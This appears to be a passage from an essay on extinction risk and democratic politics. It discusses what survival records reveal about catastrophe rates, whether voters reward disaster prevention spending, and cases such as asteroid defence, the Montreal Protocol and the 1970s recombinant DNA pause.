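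Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose multiplying the probability that a person with exactly one's own memories exists by the probability that one is that person out of all the observers in a chosen group. They argue that the choice of group does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the group is large enough, but they leave a formal theory of this for later work. Thomas's simpler approach, developed in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), is that people should normally match their confidence to the chances they know, and that ordinary reasoning about coins and volcanoes should not require a theory of existence first.

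Thomas probably has the stronger argument about extinction risk. The roulette player's survival is informative on any reasonable view of how to bet, and there is no obvious reason why surviving a volcanic threat would be different. If so, the citizens in Li and Zhou's model were right to take some comfort from surviving a threat that their government had met with mild measures.

A century of survival should not reassure voters much. Odds of 2.7 to 1 against an annual extinction risk of 1% still leave a 27% chance that the risk is that high, which would make extinction more likely than not within seventy years. Survival is even less help in telling small risks apart. Humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving a century at a risk of 0.1% a year and a 99% chance at 0.01%, so surviving a century favours the lower figure by only 1.1 to 1. Yet with eight billion people alive, the difference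 between those two risks amounts to an average of about seven million deaths a year.

### How rare are natural catastrophes?

Much longer records give much stronger evidence, and researchers have used them to set limits on natural risks while trying to avoid the selection effect.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, considered events that would permanently sterilise a planet. The hardest to rule out is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy another planet before it reached Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's age provides indirect evidence of how rare such events are. If they were frequent, few regions of space would last long, and almost all observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. The Earth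 formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom took an existing estimate of when habitable planets form and worked out how often observers would be on a planet that formed as late as Earth, given different rates of destruction. They concluded with 95% confidence that catastrophes are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. The limit was 1.6 billion years at 99% confidence and 1.1 billion at 99.9%. This also repaired the argument that particle accelerators are safe. Physicists had suggested that cosmic rays and other natural events would set off such a disaster at least a thousand times as often as the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider would. If that is correct, the collider's risk is at most about one in a trillion a year.

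Thomas considers this extra step unnecessary. Simply counting the 13.7 billion years that have passed without vacuum decay in this part of the universe gives an average interval of at least 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence. The two methods rest on opposite views about survival, but their estimates differ by less than a factor of two, so the philosophical dispute has little practical importance here.

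In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate the annual risk of human extinction from all natural causes, including unknown ones, based on how long humanity has survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. At 1 in 87,000, it would have had a one-in-ten chance. They conclude that the true risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the count starts two million years ago, with the origin of the genus *Homo*, the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

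Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then tested whether this record could be misleading. Only a species that has developed science can date its own fossils, and if science takes a long time to develop, every such species will find a long history behind it. They built four models of that development. In the simplest, science depends on a single lucky step that could come at any time. Even when they made this step extremely unlikely, their upper limits on the risk rose by less than a factor of two. When extinction is frequent, only species that develop science unusually fast develop it at all, and they find a much shorter history behind them than humanity does.

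The reasoning fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because no species could then develop it early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible because human groups developed at different speeds. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

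Evidence from other species is more convincing than these models, because humans could have evolved whether or not most of those species died out. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for typical mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, or an annual chance of about 1 in 560,000 for any one species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also examined the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which Ćirković and colleagues had suggested could have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. But some African climate records show no severe volcanic winter, people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most other great apes show no sign of a population collapse at that time.

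### Why these limits do not cover new technologies

A long record of survival is evidence only about dangers that existed throughout it and have not grown since. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear war and engineered microorganisms from their limits, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude all human-made risks. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty of humanity's 200,000 years, and the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* says further breakthroughs will likely make even more devastating weapons possible.

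The table shows how little a short record can establish. Its limits are based on Thomas's view that survival is ordinary evidence, and they are calculated exactly because the rule of three is inaccurate for short periods. People who accept the anthropic shadow would say that even these limits are too reassuring for a catastrophe certain to kill everyone.

| Years without a catastrophe | Annual risks ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of such a record if the true risk is 0.1% a year |
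|---|---|---|
| 3 | Above 63% | 99.7% |
| 10 | Above 26% | 99% |
| 80 | Above 3.7% | 92% |
| 200,000 | Above 0.0015% | Practically zero |

If humanity had faced a 0.1% annual risk of extinction throughout its history, it would almost certainly have died out by now. A ten-year-old technology that posed the same risk would very probably not have caused extinction yet.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to illustrate how far a modern danger could exceed the natural limits. President John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. Both the chance of war and the chance that it would cause extinction are guesses, so the calculation shows only that such a risk is compatible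 with the natural record.

Some dangers are only partly natural. A new disease might once have wiped out a single region, but modern travel could carry it everywhere. The limits on natural extinction risk still help us judge such dangers. Anyone who puts the extinction risk from natural diseases above 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have raised it at least 14-fold, and perhaps more than 870-fold.

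### When a minister says that it has never happened

A minister can reasonably argue that an asteroid is unlikely to wipe out humanity because none has in 200,000 years, and other species have a far longer record of survival. The same argument is weak for a technology that is ten years old. Voters could ask how long the danger has existed and whether it is growing. If it is growing, even the table understates the current risk, because the years without a catastrophe came when the risk was lower.

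To judge the risk, voters would need evidence other than the absence of past catastrophes, such as experiments, knowledge of how the technology works, or near misses, which leave witnesses. Insurers have the same difficulty because they usually set prices from past losses, and there are none for a catastrophe of this kind.

If a dam collapses, the minister who called it safe has to stop saying so, and voters can remember who said it. But if the danger is human extinction, then at every election, even the final one before an extinction, ministers can truthfully say that it has never happened.

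## Do voters reward politicians who prevent disasters?

Researchers can study how voters treat a government that built levees, but not one that prevented extinction. Much of this research is American, and its results seem to conflict. County election returns show no sign that voters reward prevention, but surveys show that most people prefer prevention to relief after a disaster.

### Fifteen dollars saved and no votes won

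Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether the president's party did better in counties where the federal government had spent more on disaster relief or prevention in the three years before the vote. They studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the 3,141 U.S. counties. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Prevention, which they call preparedness, included flood-control works, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes.

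Florida has more hurricanes than Ohio and also votes differently, so a simple comparison of counties would mislead. Healy and Malhotra therefore used county fixed effects, which compare each county only with itself at other elections. They also used year fixed effects, which remove nationwide swings, such as those caused by a recession. This let them test whether a county moved towards the president's party, relative to the national swing, when it received unusually large sums.

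Natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year between 1985 and 2004, at 2008 prices. The federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on prevention, a ratio of almost 16 to 1. The gap widened over the period, as the table shows. The table excludes grants to fire departments, which grew after 11 September 2001, mostly because of terrorism.

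| Election | Relief per person in the three years before | Prevention per person in the three years before | Prevention for each dollar of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | 28 cents |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | 14 cents |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | 3 cents |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | 5 cents |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | 1 cent |

When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. They found no detectable gain from the same increase in prevention spending. Their central estimate was slightly below zero, and the margin of error allows for a gain of at most about 0.12 points.

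Yet prevention was the better use of the money. Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with prevention spending over the previous two election cycles, and found that 1% more spending was associated with 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle in the last three cycles, so a 0.105% reduction would save $49.4 million. Prevention spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1% increase would cost $6.7 million. That works out to $7.37 of damage avoided for each dollar spent, within a single election cycle.

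A levee also keeps working after the next election. To value the later savings, Healy and Malhotra assumed that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere and that defences lose 6% of their effectiveness a year. At those rates, a dollar saved one election cycle from now is worth about 68 cents, one saved two cycles from now about 46 cents, and so on. A saving of $7.37 in every future cycle is then worth about $15 in total.

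They caution that this is an average return. A government that pays for the most urgent projects first will save less with its next dollar than with those already spent, so the figure does not mean that another billion dollars would prevent fifteen billion dollars of damage. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error for a single cycle that runs from roughly $1.60 to $13, though even the low end is more than the dollar spent.

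### Why might prevention win no votes?

Healy and Malhotra considered five explanations. Voters may prefer money paid to them personally, as relief often is, to public works that protect a whole town. They may not notice prevention, partly because journalists find a rescue more newsworthy than a drainage scheme. A project may prevent damage only after the president who funded it has left office, so somebody else gets the credit. Even voters who notice a levee can't see how bad the flood would have been without it. Finally, voters may care more about the present than the future.

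Healy and Malhotra found little support for some of these explanations. If the main problem were that voters credited the wrong administration, they should have rewarded projects that one administration both started and finished, but they did not. If voters were short-sighted and judged mainly on recent events, spending in the final year of a term should have mattered more than earlier spending, but the effects were similar. Large projects, which ought to be easier to notice, won no more votes than small ones. However, Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not rule out that most voters were unaware of even the large projects.

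Voters rewarded disaster relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of prevention money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would also reward prevention spending of this kind.

### What people say they want

Surveys can measure what voters want, which election returns don't show. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, published in the *Journal of Politics* in April 2026, Martin Gilens, Tali Mendelberg and Nicholas Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government put prevention first. The preference was only about five points weaker in 2023, when Covid-19 was less on people's minds.

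Respondents' answers seem considered. Before explaining the difference between prevention and relief, Gilens and colleagues asked people to write down their thoughts about disaster spending. About 30% mentioned prevention and 33% mentioned relief. Respondents later read arguments for both sides, and prevention kept nearly all of its lead. One argument for relief was that officials can more easily misuse money for prevention, which respondents rated between a fair and a good reason. In Gailmard and Patty's model, a similar suspicion leads rational voters to punish prevention spending.

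One part of the survey asked about a hypothetical governor seeking re-election. Each respondent rated how likely they would be to vote for the governor in four situations, in which the governor had increased spending on prevention, on relief, on both or on neither. Gilens and colleagues told respondents that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Spending more on prevention raised the share who would definitely vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief. Across the whole range of answers, from "definitely would not vote" to "definitely would vote", the benefit from prevention was 3.3 times as large as the benefit from relief.

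To see whether people vote the way they answer surveys, Gilens and colleagues searched for state ballot measures on natural disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. They found twelve, eleven of which state legislatures had referred to voters. Voters approved nine of those eleven (82%), compared with 75% of all measures referred by legislatures in a similar period. Texas voters approved about $800 million for flood projects, and New Jersey voters approved $400 million for dams and flood control.

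The ballot results show that voters will sometimes pay for prevention, but not that it is especially popular. One more defeat among the eleven would have put the approval rate below the average. The category is also loosely defined. It includes a Louisiana measure that let the state use its reserve fund for the costs of federally declared disasters, which sounds more like relief than prevention.

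The largest bond measure on the list, for $4 billion of flood protection in California, passed in 2006 with 64% of the vote. Healy and Malhotra write that experts had called the danger from the state's Central Valley levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but that California took large-scale action only after Hurricane Katrina that August. Supporters of the measure cited Katrina in their ballot argument. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the proposed spending would not directly protect.

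### Does living through a disaster change people's minds?

Californians evidently learned something from a flood in Louisiana, but Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, found no sign that the victims of a disaster learn even more. They asked 2,618 Americans how they would divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. People who reported that a disaster had affected their household in the past ten years gave no more to preparation than people who reported none. The result was the same when Bechtel and Mannino used records of damage and injuries in each respondent's county. Patient people and people who cared strongly about the environment were more willing to pay for prevention.

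This finding counts against the claim that voters who survive a disaster will demand better protection from the next one. If survivors learn little, a catastrophe without survivors removes less political pressure than the claim implies. But Bechtel and Mannino compared people within one country at one time. A disaster that dominates the national news can change the minds of both victims and distant viewers, and a comparison between those two groups would not show that shift.

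Whatever people learn may also fade. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the city's top two priorities for rebuilding. Healy and Malhotra report that by mid-2008 only 2% named hurricane protection as the top concern. The difference between the questions exaggerates the fall but is unlikely to explain all of it.

The median respondent in Bechtel and Mannino's survey gave 48% of the money to preparation. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is significantly below half, while Gilens and colleagues cite it as evidence of strong support, because the government spent a much smaller share on prevention. Gilens and colleagues have the better argument. In Healy and Malhotra's figures, prevention received about 6% of combined spending on prevention and relief, so a government that followed the median respondent would raise prevention's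 share eightfold.

Support also depends on what people know. Respondents who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion moved about $5 million more of the $100 million to preparation. Price had less influence than an economist might expect. Bechtel and Mannino described a dam that would reduce flood damage by about $20 million on a river that floods once every ten years. Lowering the dam's cost from $14 million to $2 million raised average support by about half a point on a ten-point scale.

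### What politicians think voters want

Politicians may neglect prevention because they misjudge the public. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and ordinary Americans. The public was equally interested in prevention and relief, but the legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. They also gave more weight to public support for relief than to public support for prevention. Gilens and colleagues add that members of the public who saw their state's spending figures wanted both prevention and relief spending to be about six times as high, on average.

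The mistaken belief that preventing disasters wins no votes can sustain itself. A legislator who thinks that levees win no votes will not campaign on them, so voters will not hear who funded them. The legislator then gains no votes from the levees and has no reason to change their mind.

Politicians who act to prevent disasters may lose votes for it. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini, in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, found that members of Congress became more likely to support environmental regulation in the year after a hurricane hit their districts. The change lasted, and they lost votes at the following elections. It came mainly from members in safe seats, who were least likely to be voted out as a result. Environmental regulation divides the parties more than flood defences do, and much of its benefit goes to people outside the district, so a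 member who won money for a local sea wall might do better.

### Wanting prevention without knowing who provided it

The surveys and the county returns are compatible, because the governor experiment gave people information that real voters rarely have. Suppose that news of an incumbent's prevention spending would win over 10% of the voters who heard it, roughly as in the experiment, but that only 1% of voters hear it. The incumbent would then gain a tenth of a percentage point, which Healy and Malhotra could not have distinguished from zero.

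Federal prevention spending was easy to miss. It came to $1.59 a person in the three years before the 2000 election. Across all five elections, about two-thirds of the county records show no such spending.

Publicity may help politicians get credit for prevention. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million each under Project Impact, a programme that involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the vote for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 points more favourable in these communities' counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. News coverage can also influence officials directly. Gilens and colleagues describe an experiment in which some local officials learned that a newspaper had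 covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. These officials became more willing to support repairs, even though the repairs required a substantial tax increase.

But lack of information is probably not the whole explanation. Clearing debris after a storm is at least as visible as building a levee, and voters didn't reward that either. They rewarded payments to individuals, so a president might get more credit for helping a family raise its house above flood level than for building a levee that the whole town can see.

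Party loyalty may also limit the effect of publicity. In a poll reported in Change Research's *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community*, 63% of Republicans had confidence in the federal government's readiness for disasters, compared with 11% of Democrats. If voters rely on their party to tell them whether a government has prepared well, more facts about its preparations may not change many votes.

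The surveys probably overstate the reward for prevention. Gilens and colleagues told respondents that prevention is "when government spends ahead to prevent a future disaster", which assumes that the spending works. Respondents also knew almost nothing else about the governor, whereas in a real election they would know the governor's party, the state of the economy and the name of an opponent. And the questions about the governor appear to have come after the list of arguments, one of which was that a dollar of prevention saves fifteen.

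The county returns record real votes, but politicians do not hand out money at random. A county received 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote it had given the president's party at the previous election. Relief may therefore be a result of votes as well as a cause. Healy and Malhotra allowed for previous votes and recent damage, but they could not measure everything that affects both spending and elections. Voters might also credit somebody other than the president, but governors gained no significant reward for federal spending on relief or preparedness, and the estimates for senators were too imprecise to tell.

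The most plausible reading is that voters seldom hear about prevention but would reward it if they did, though by less than the governor experiment suggests. Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure", but election returns can't show that much.

### If voters punish bad luck

Voters could also reward prevention without knowing about it. If they blame the government whenever a flood ruins their homes, a president who prevents a flood avoids losing their votes.

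Researchers have long disputed whether voters behave this way. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that voters punish incumbents for droughts, floods and other events that no government controls, a pattern they called blind retrospection. In their most famous example, they found that President Woodrow Wilson lost votes in New Jersey's beach counties after a series of shark attacks off the state in the summer of 1916. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall examined fatal shark attacks throughout American history and found little evidence that such attacks generally hurt the president's party. They argued that the New Jersey result could easily have arisen by chance. Achen and Bartels defended their finding in a 2018 reply.

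Studies of how voters react to floods are more relevant here than studies of shark attacks, but their results are mixed. Gasper and Reeves found that storm damage cost incumbents votes. In Healy and Malhotra's data, disaster damage had only a small negative effect on the president's vote, which they could not distinguish from zero. The effect roughly doubled when they counted only damage in the year before the election. If voters punish bad luck, preventing a flood saves votes for whoever is in office when it would have come, but probably not many.

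### The fight over American prevention money

Recent American policy shows how politicians treat disaster prevention when few voters visibly defend it. During President Trump's first term, FEMA launched the Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) grant programme, which pays for projects undertaken before a disaster to reduce the damage it would cause. State, local and tribal governments compete for the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026), they requested $15.7 billion in the first four rounds, more than three times the amount available.

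In April 2025, early in Trump's second term, FEMA announced that it was ending BRIC. It had criticised the programme as wasteful, according to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA to Offer $1 Billion for Disaster Resilience After Lawsuit* (2026). Twenty states sued in July. The agency's acting head then told the court that FEMA had not ended BRIC, "contrary to publicity otherwise." In December the judge ruled that the government had ended it unlawfully.

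FEMA said it would comply but gave no timetable, so the states went back to court. In March 2026, Judge Richard Stearns gave the agency 21 days to invite new applications. He acknowledged that layoffs, a budget freeze and a change of leadership at its parent department had contributed to the delay (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). FEMA reopened the programme later that month with $1 billion (Angueira, 2026, *FEMA complies with court order to resume major disaster preparedness grant program*).

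By then the interruption had left communities scrambling to scale back projects they had planned for years (Brey, 2026, *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear*). The Congressional Research Service found that by the end of March FEMA had formally committed only $1 billion of the $4.6 billion it had chosen to award since 2020. Much of that backlog may be due to the time it takes to approve and build flood defences.

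Funding had not returned to normal by the autumn. Lawrence (2026) reports in *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience* that in late October, shortly before the midterm elections, FEMA offered $400 million to reduce flooding and awarded nearly $900 million in grants for recovery and prevention. At the same time, it was shifting responsibility to local governments. WWAY's *FEMA approves more than $187 Million for North Carolina toward hazard mitigation* (2026) reports that in November the agency approved that money through a mix of recovery and prevention programmes, including BRIC.

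That month, the Society of Environmental Journalists excerpted an article under the title *Disaster-Prone Communities Face Cuts and Slowdowns in Federal Help* (2026). The article reported that the administration was still scaling back or stalling such help. It described Pamela Sears and her husband, who had lived in a 35-foot motorhome in Florida since two hurricanes flooded their house in 2024. She was seeking federal money to raise the house at least 14 feet above sea level.

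State governments and a judge saved BRIC without voters having to act. The states stood to lose specific projects, and they could cite a law that required the government to fund prevention. The episode shows that prevention can survive without an electoral reward when somebody has both a reason to defend it and a legal right to do so, but not whether voters would have punished the cancellation.

### From floods to extinction

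Voters survive floods, so a lack of survivors cannot explain Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters don't reward spending on disaster preparedness. The most likely cause is that voters don't see when prevention works, which would also be true of a programme that lowered the risk of extinction. If this already removes nearly all of the electoral reward for prevention, the lack of survivors could reduce that reward only slightly further.

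In one respect, floods may give politicians worse incentives than extinction risks do. A president who neglected the levees can still send relief payments after a flood, and Healy and Malhotra's estimates suggest that these payments will win votes, which makes neglect less politically risky. Nobody can send relief after an extinction, so a politician who worries about that danger can offer only prevention.

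The surveys are somewhat encouraging. If Bechtel and Mannino are right that people who have been through a disaster are no keener on prevention than people who have not, then support for prevention does not depend on personal experience, which no one can have of an unsurvivable catastrophe. But the respondents had all heard of floods and epidemics. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on work by Anderson and colleagues, reports that figures for a state's past disaster costs can persuade voters to support prevention even without estimates of future damage, but no such figures exist for extinction.

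Nobody could repeat Healy and Malhotra's calculation of what prevention is worth for extinction risks, because it requires a record of disasters that happened in some places and not in others. Their way of measuring votes would also fail, because it compares counties that received more protection with counties that received less and discards any swing common to the whole country. A programme that made extinction less likely would protect every county equally, so the method would show no effect even if grateful voters re-elected the president because of it.

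## Have democracies acted against catastrophes that nobody had lived through?

Governments and scientists have sometimes acted against dangers that had not yet harmed anyone they knew of, so prevention does not always have to wait for angry survivors. The best-known examples are American asteroid defence, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and a pause in genetic engineering research in the 1970s. However, nobody can measure how voters would reward a government for lowering the risk of extinction.

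### Asteroids

An asteroid more than about a kilometre wide could cause a global catastrophe, and one about ten times as wide probably killed off the dinosaurs. No human has seen an impact on that scale on Earth. George Brown, a California Democrat with a physics degree who chaired the House science committee, did much to advance the issue in the American Congress. Under his leadership, according to NASA, Congress first asked the space agency to study the danger in 1991. The resulting 1992 report proposed a telescope survey called Spaceguard.

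In July 1994 the fragments of a comet, Shoemaker-Levy 9, hit Jupiter and left dark scars, some as large as the Earth, that amateurs could see through small telescopes. Ćirković and colleagues recommend this sort of evidence, because everyone on Earth survives an impact on Jupiter and can study it. Brown's committee pressed NASA again, and in 1998 the agency set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. It reached that target by about 2011, having spent roughly $4 million a year, or some $50 million in total. Astronomers found nearly all the asteroids that could threaten civilisation, and none of those found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

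The search for smaller asteroids, which could destroy a city or a region, went less well. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money. For the next five years the search received less than NASA headquarters spent on staff travel (Dreier, 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). NASA missed the deadline, and by April 2025 it had found about 45% (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy*).

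Spending did eventually rise. The table combines Dreier's figures with those in NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Planetary defence spending | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | The 2005 target still had no money attached |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | The White House wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | NASA planned to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
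| 2019 | About $150 million | NASA was building DART, a spacecraft to test deflection |
| 2026 (requested) | $304.2 million | NASA was building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope to find asteroids |
| 2028 (projected) | $81.0 million | NEO Surveyor should be in space |

The case for searching for asteroids was no stronger in 2010 than in 2005, so Dreier attributes the growth in spending to other interests. NASA needed to find an asteroid for astronauts to visit, and its budget requests for 2011 and 2014 gave this as a reason to spend more on the search. Congress began paying for DART before NASA formally proposed it, probably because the Maryland laboratory that would manage the mission had no other planetary missions to follow its current work. The White House had already settled the 2014 increase when a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, injuring more than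 1,000 people.

In September 2022, DART hit the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger companion from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 23 minutes, according to Paoletta (2022), *NASA says DART's asteroid impact was a huge success*. The orbit shortened by 32 minutes; ten would have met expectations. The mission cost at least $324.5 million, according to The Planetary Society's *Cost of the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) mission*, or about a dollar per American.

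NASA has also found a way around the problem that Benoît and Dubra identified, in which officials keep quiet about a risk because the disaster probably won't happen and they would then look incompetent. Its rules require it to alert the White House and Congress whenever an asteroid more than 10 metres wide has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. In January 2025 an asteroid called 2024 YR4 passed that threshold. Its chance of impact in 2032 peaked at 3.1%, and at 60 metres wide it could have devastated a city, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026). By late February astronomers had all but ruled out an impact with the Earth. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) explains how the James Webb Space Telescope later eliminated the remaining 4% chance that it would hit the Moon. Officials who have to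 issue a warning at 1% don't look incompetent when the asteroid misses. The rule works because astronomers agree on how to calculate the odds, which is rarely true of other catastrophes.

Voters approve of this work, but it does not decide how they vote. The inspector general cites a poll in which six in ten Americans called asteroid monitoring a top priority for NASA. Yet space science "was not an electoral issue" in the November 2026 midterms, according to The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026). A smaller group of enthusiasts may matter more. After the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47%, they sent Congress nearly 85,000 messages, and Congress rejected almost all the cuts. Kiraly (2026), in *You just saved NASA's budget*, credits the campaign, though he works for the advocacy group that helped run it. NEO Surveyor was never among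 the proposed cancellations, and Congress gave it $300 million for 2026, more than the White House had requested.

The programme is still fragile. Earlier funding shortages delayed NEO Surveyor's launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised its cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. In May 2025 NASA's planetary defence office had one full-time civil servant. AGU (2026) reports that a House committee has proposed $283.7 million for the telescope in 2027. In mid-November, however, Congress had still not agreed on a budget.

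### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight would break them apart, and the chlorine they released would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any such loss, but many Americans stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and in 1978 the federal government banned most of them. Manufacturers already had cheap substitutes for CFCs in spray cans, but they kept selling CFCs for refrigeration, foam and cleaning electronics.

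In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly 40%. Satellite maps soon showed the public a "hole". Researchers were still flying aircraft over Antarctica to find out whether CFCs had caused it when two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later agreed to phase them out completely.

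The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion by 2075 and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs. The biggest, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986, and a treaty would also stop rivals from undercutting it with the older, cheaper gases. Ordinary people influenced the outcome mainly through what they bought, and the issue did not decide any national election.

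The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans on the strength of a theory that they would damage the ozone layer. Governments accepted costlier limits only after scientists had measured ozone loss over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives. When a danger first does visible harm somewhere remote, people can learn from it before much of the harm reaches them.

### Biologists pause their own experiments

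In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. The biologist Robert Pollack asked Berg what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg shelved the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the group.

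The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued its own guidelines in 1976. Voters had no part in this until the summer of 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT. A panel of residents studied the research for several months and recommended letting it continue with extra precautions.

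The biologists had almost no evidence of harm, only their knowledge of how viruses and bacteria behave. But the people who had to understand the danger were the ones doing the experiments, and they were few enough that a colleague would probably have noticed anyone who cheated. They also had a selfish reason to act, since restraint might keep politicians from imposing stricter rules. As years passed without an accident, regulators relaxed the guidelines. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret the alarm. He may have been right that the danger was small, though the lack of accidents does not prove it.

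### What made action possible

Prevention was a small burden in these cases, at least compared with the harm people feared. A seven-month delay inconvenienced a few laboratories, and $4 million a year is a tiny sum for the American government. The Montreal Protocol cost far more, but it required changes from an industry with few large producers. Experts could also speak directly to the people making the decisions, and the biologists made the decisions themselves. Asteroid hunters could point doubters to the comet that hit Jupiter, and ozone negotiators could show them the Antarctic maps.

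No politician had to win an election on any of these issues. This fits the view that elections give little reward for preventing unfamiliar disasters, but it counts against the stronger claim that democracies therefore cannot prevent them. Committee chairs, civil servants and scientists can act without much encouragement from voters if nobody powerful objects. Voters' lack of interest matters more when prevention is expensive or threatens a large industry.

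These examples are also famous because they succeeded. A fairer test would count how many of the serious warnings that experts gave in a given year led to action. That would include cases such as the volcanic ash that closed much of European airspace in 2010. British scientists had already warned of the danger, and a government panel had considered it in 2005, but Britain added volcanoes to its National Risk Register only in 2012. The examples also differ in what was at stake, since only the largest asteroids threatened human survival, while the most likely result of ozone loss or an escaped microbe was a survivable disaster. The response to asteroids is therefore the only example here of a democracy acting against extinction, and it cost very little.

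### The pandemic that everyone lived through

Governments had far more experience of epidemics than of asteroid impacts. *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) describes SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika as "warning shots". Yet by early 2020 many rich countries lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity. Britain had even simulated an influenza pandemic in 2016, in an exercise called Cygnus, and concluded that it was not ready for a severe one. In 2019 the American health department ran Crimson Contagion, a simulation in which an influenza from China killed 586,000 Americans.

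Earlier scares had led to some spending. In 2005, when a deadly bird flu was spreading in Asia, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic. But during the 2009 swine flu pandemic the government handed out most of the high-grade masks in the national stockpile, and it did not replace most of them before COVID-19. Experts in this case had good evidence and access to ministers. But preparing also means paying thousands of hospitals, laboratories and factories every year, including the many years without a pandemic.

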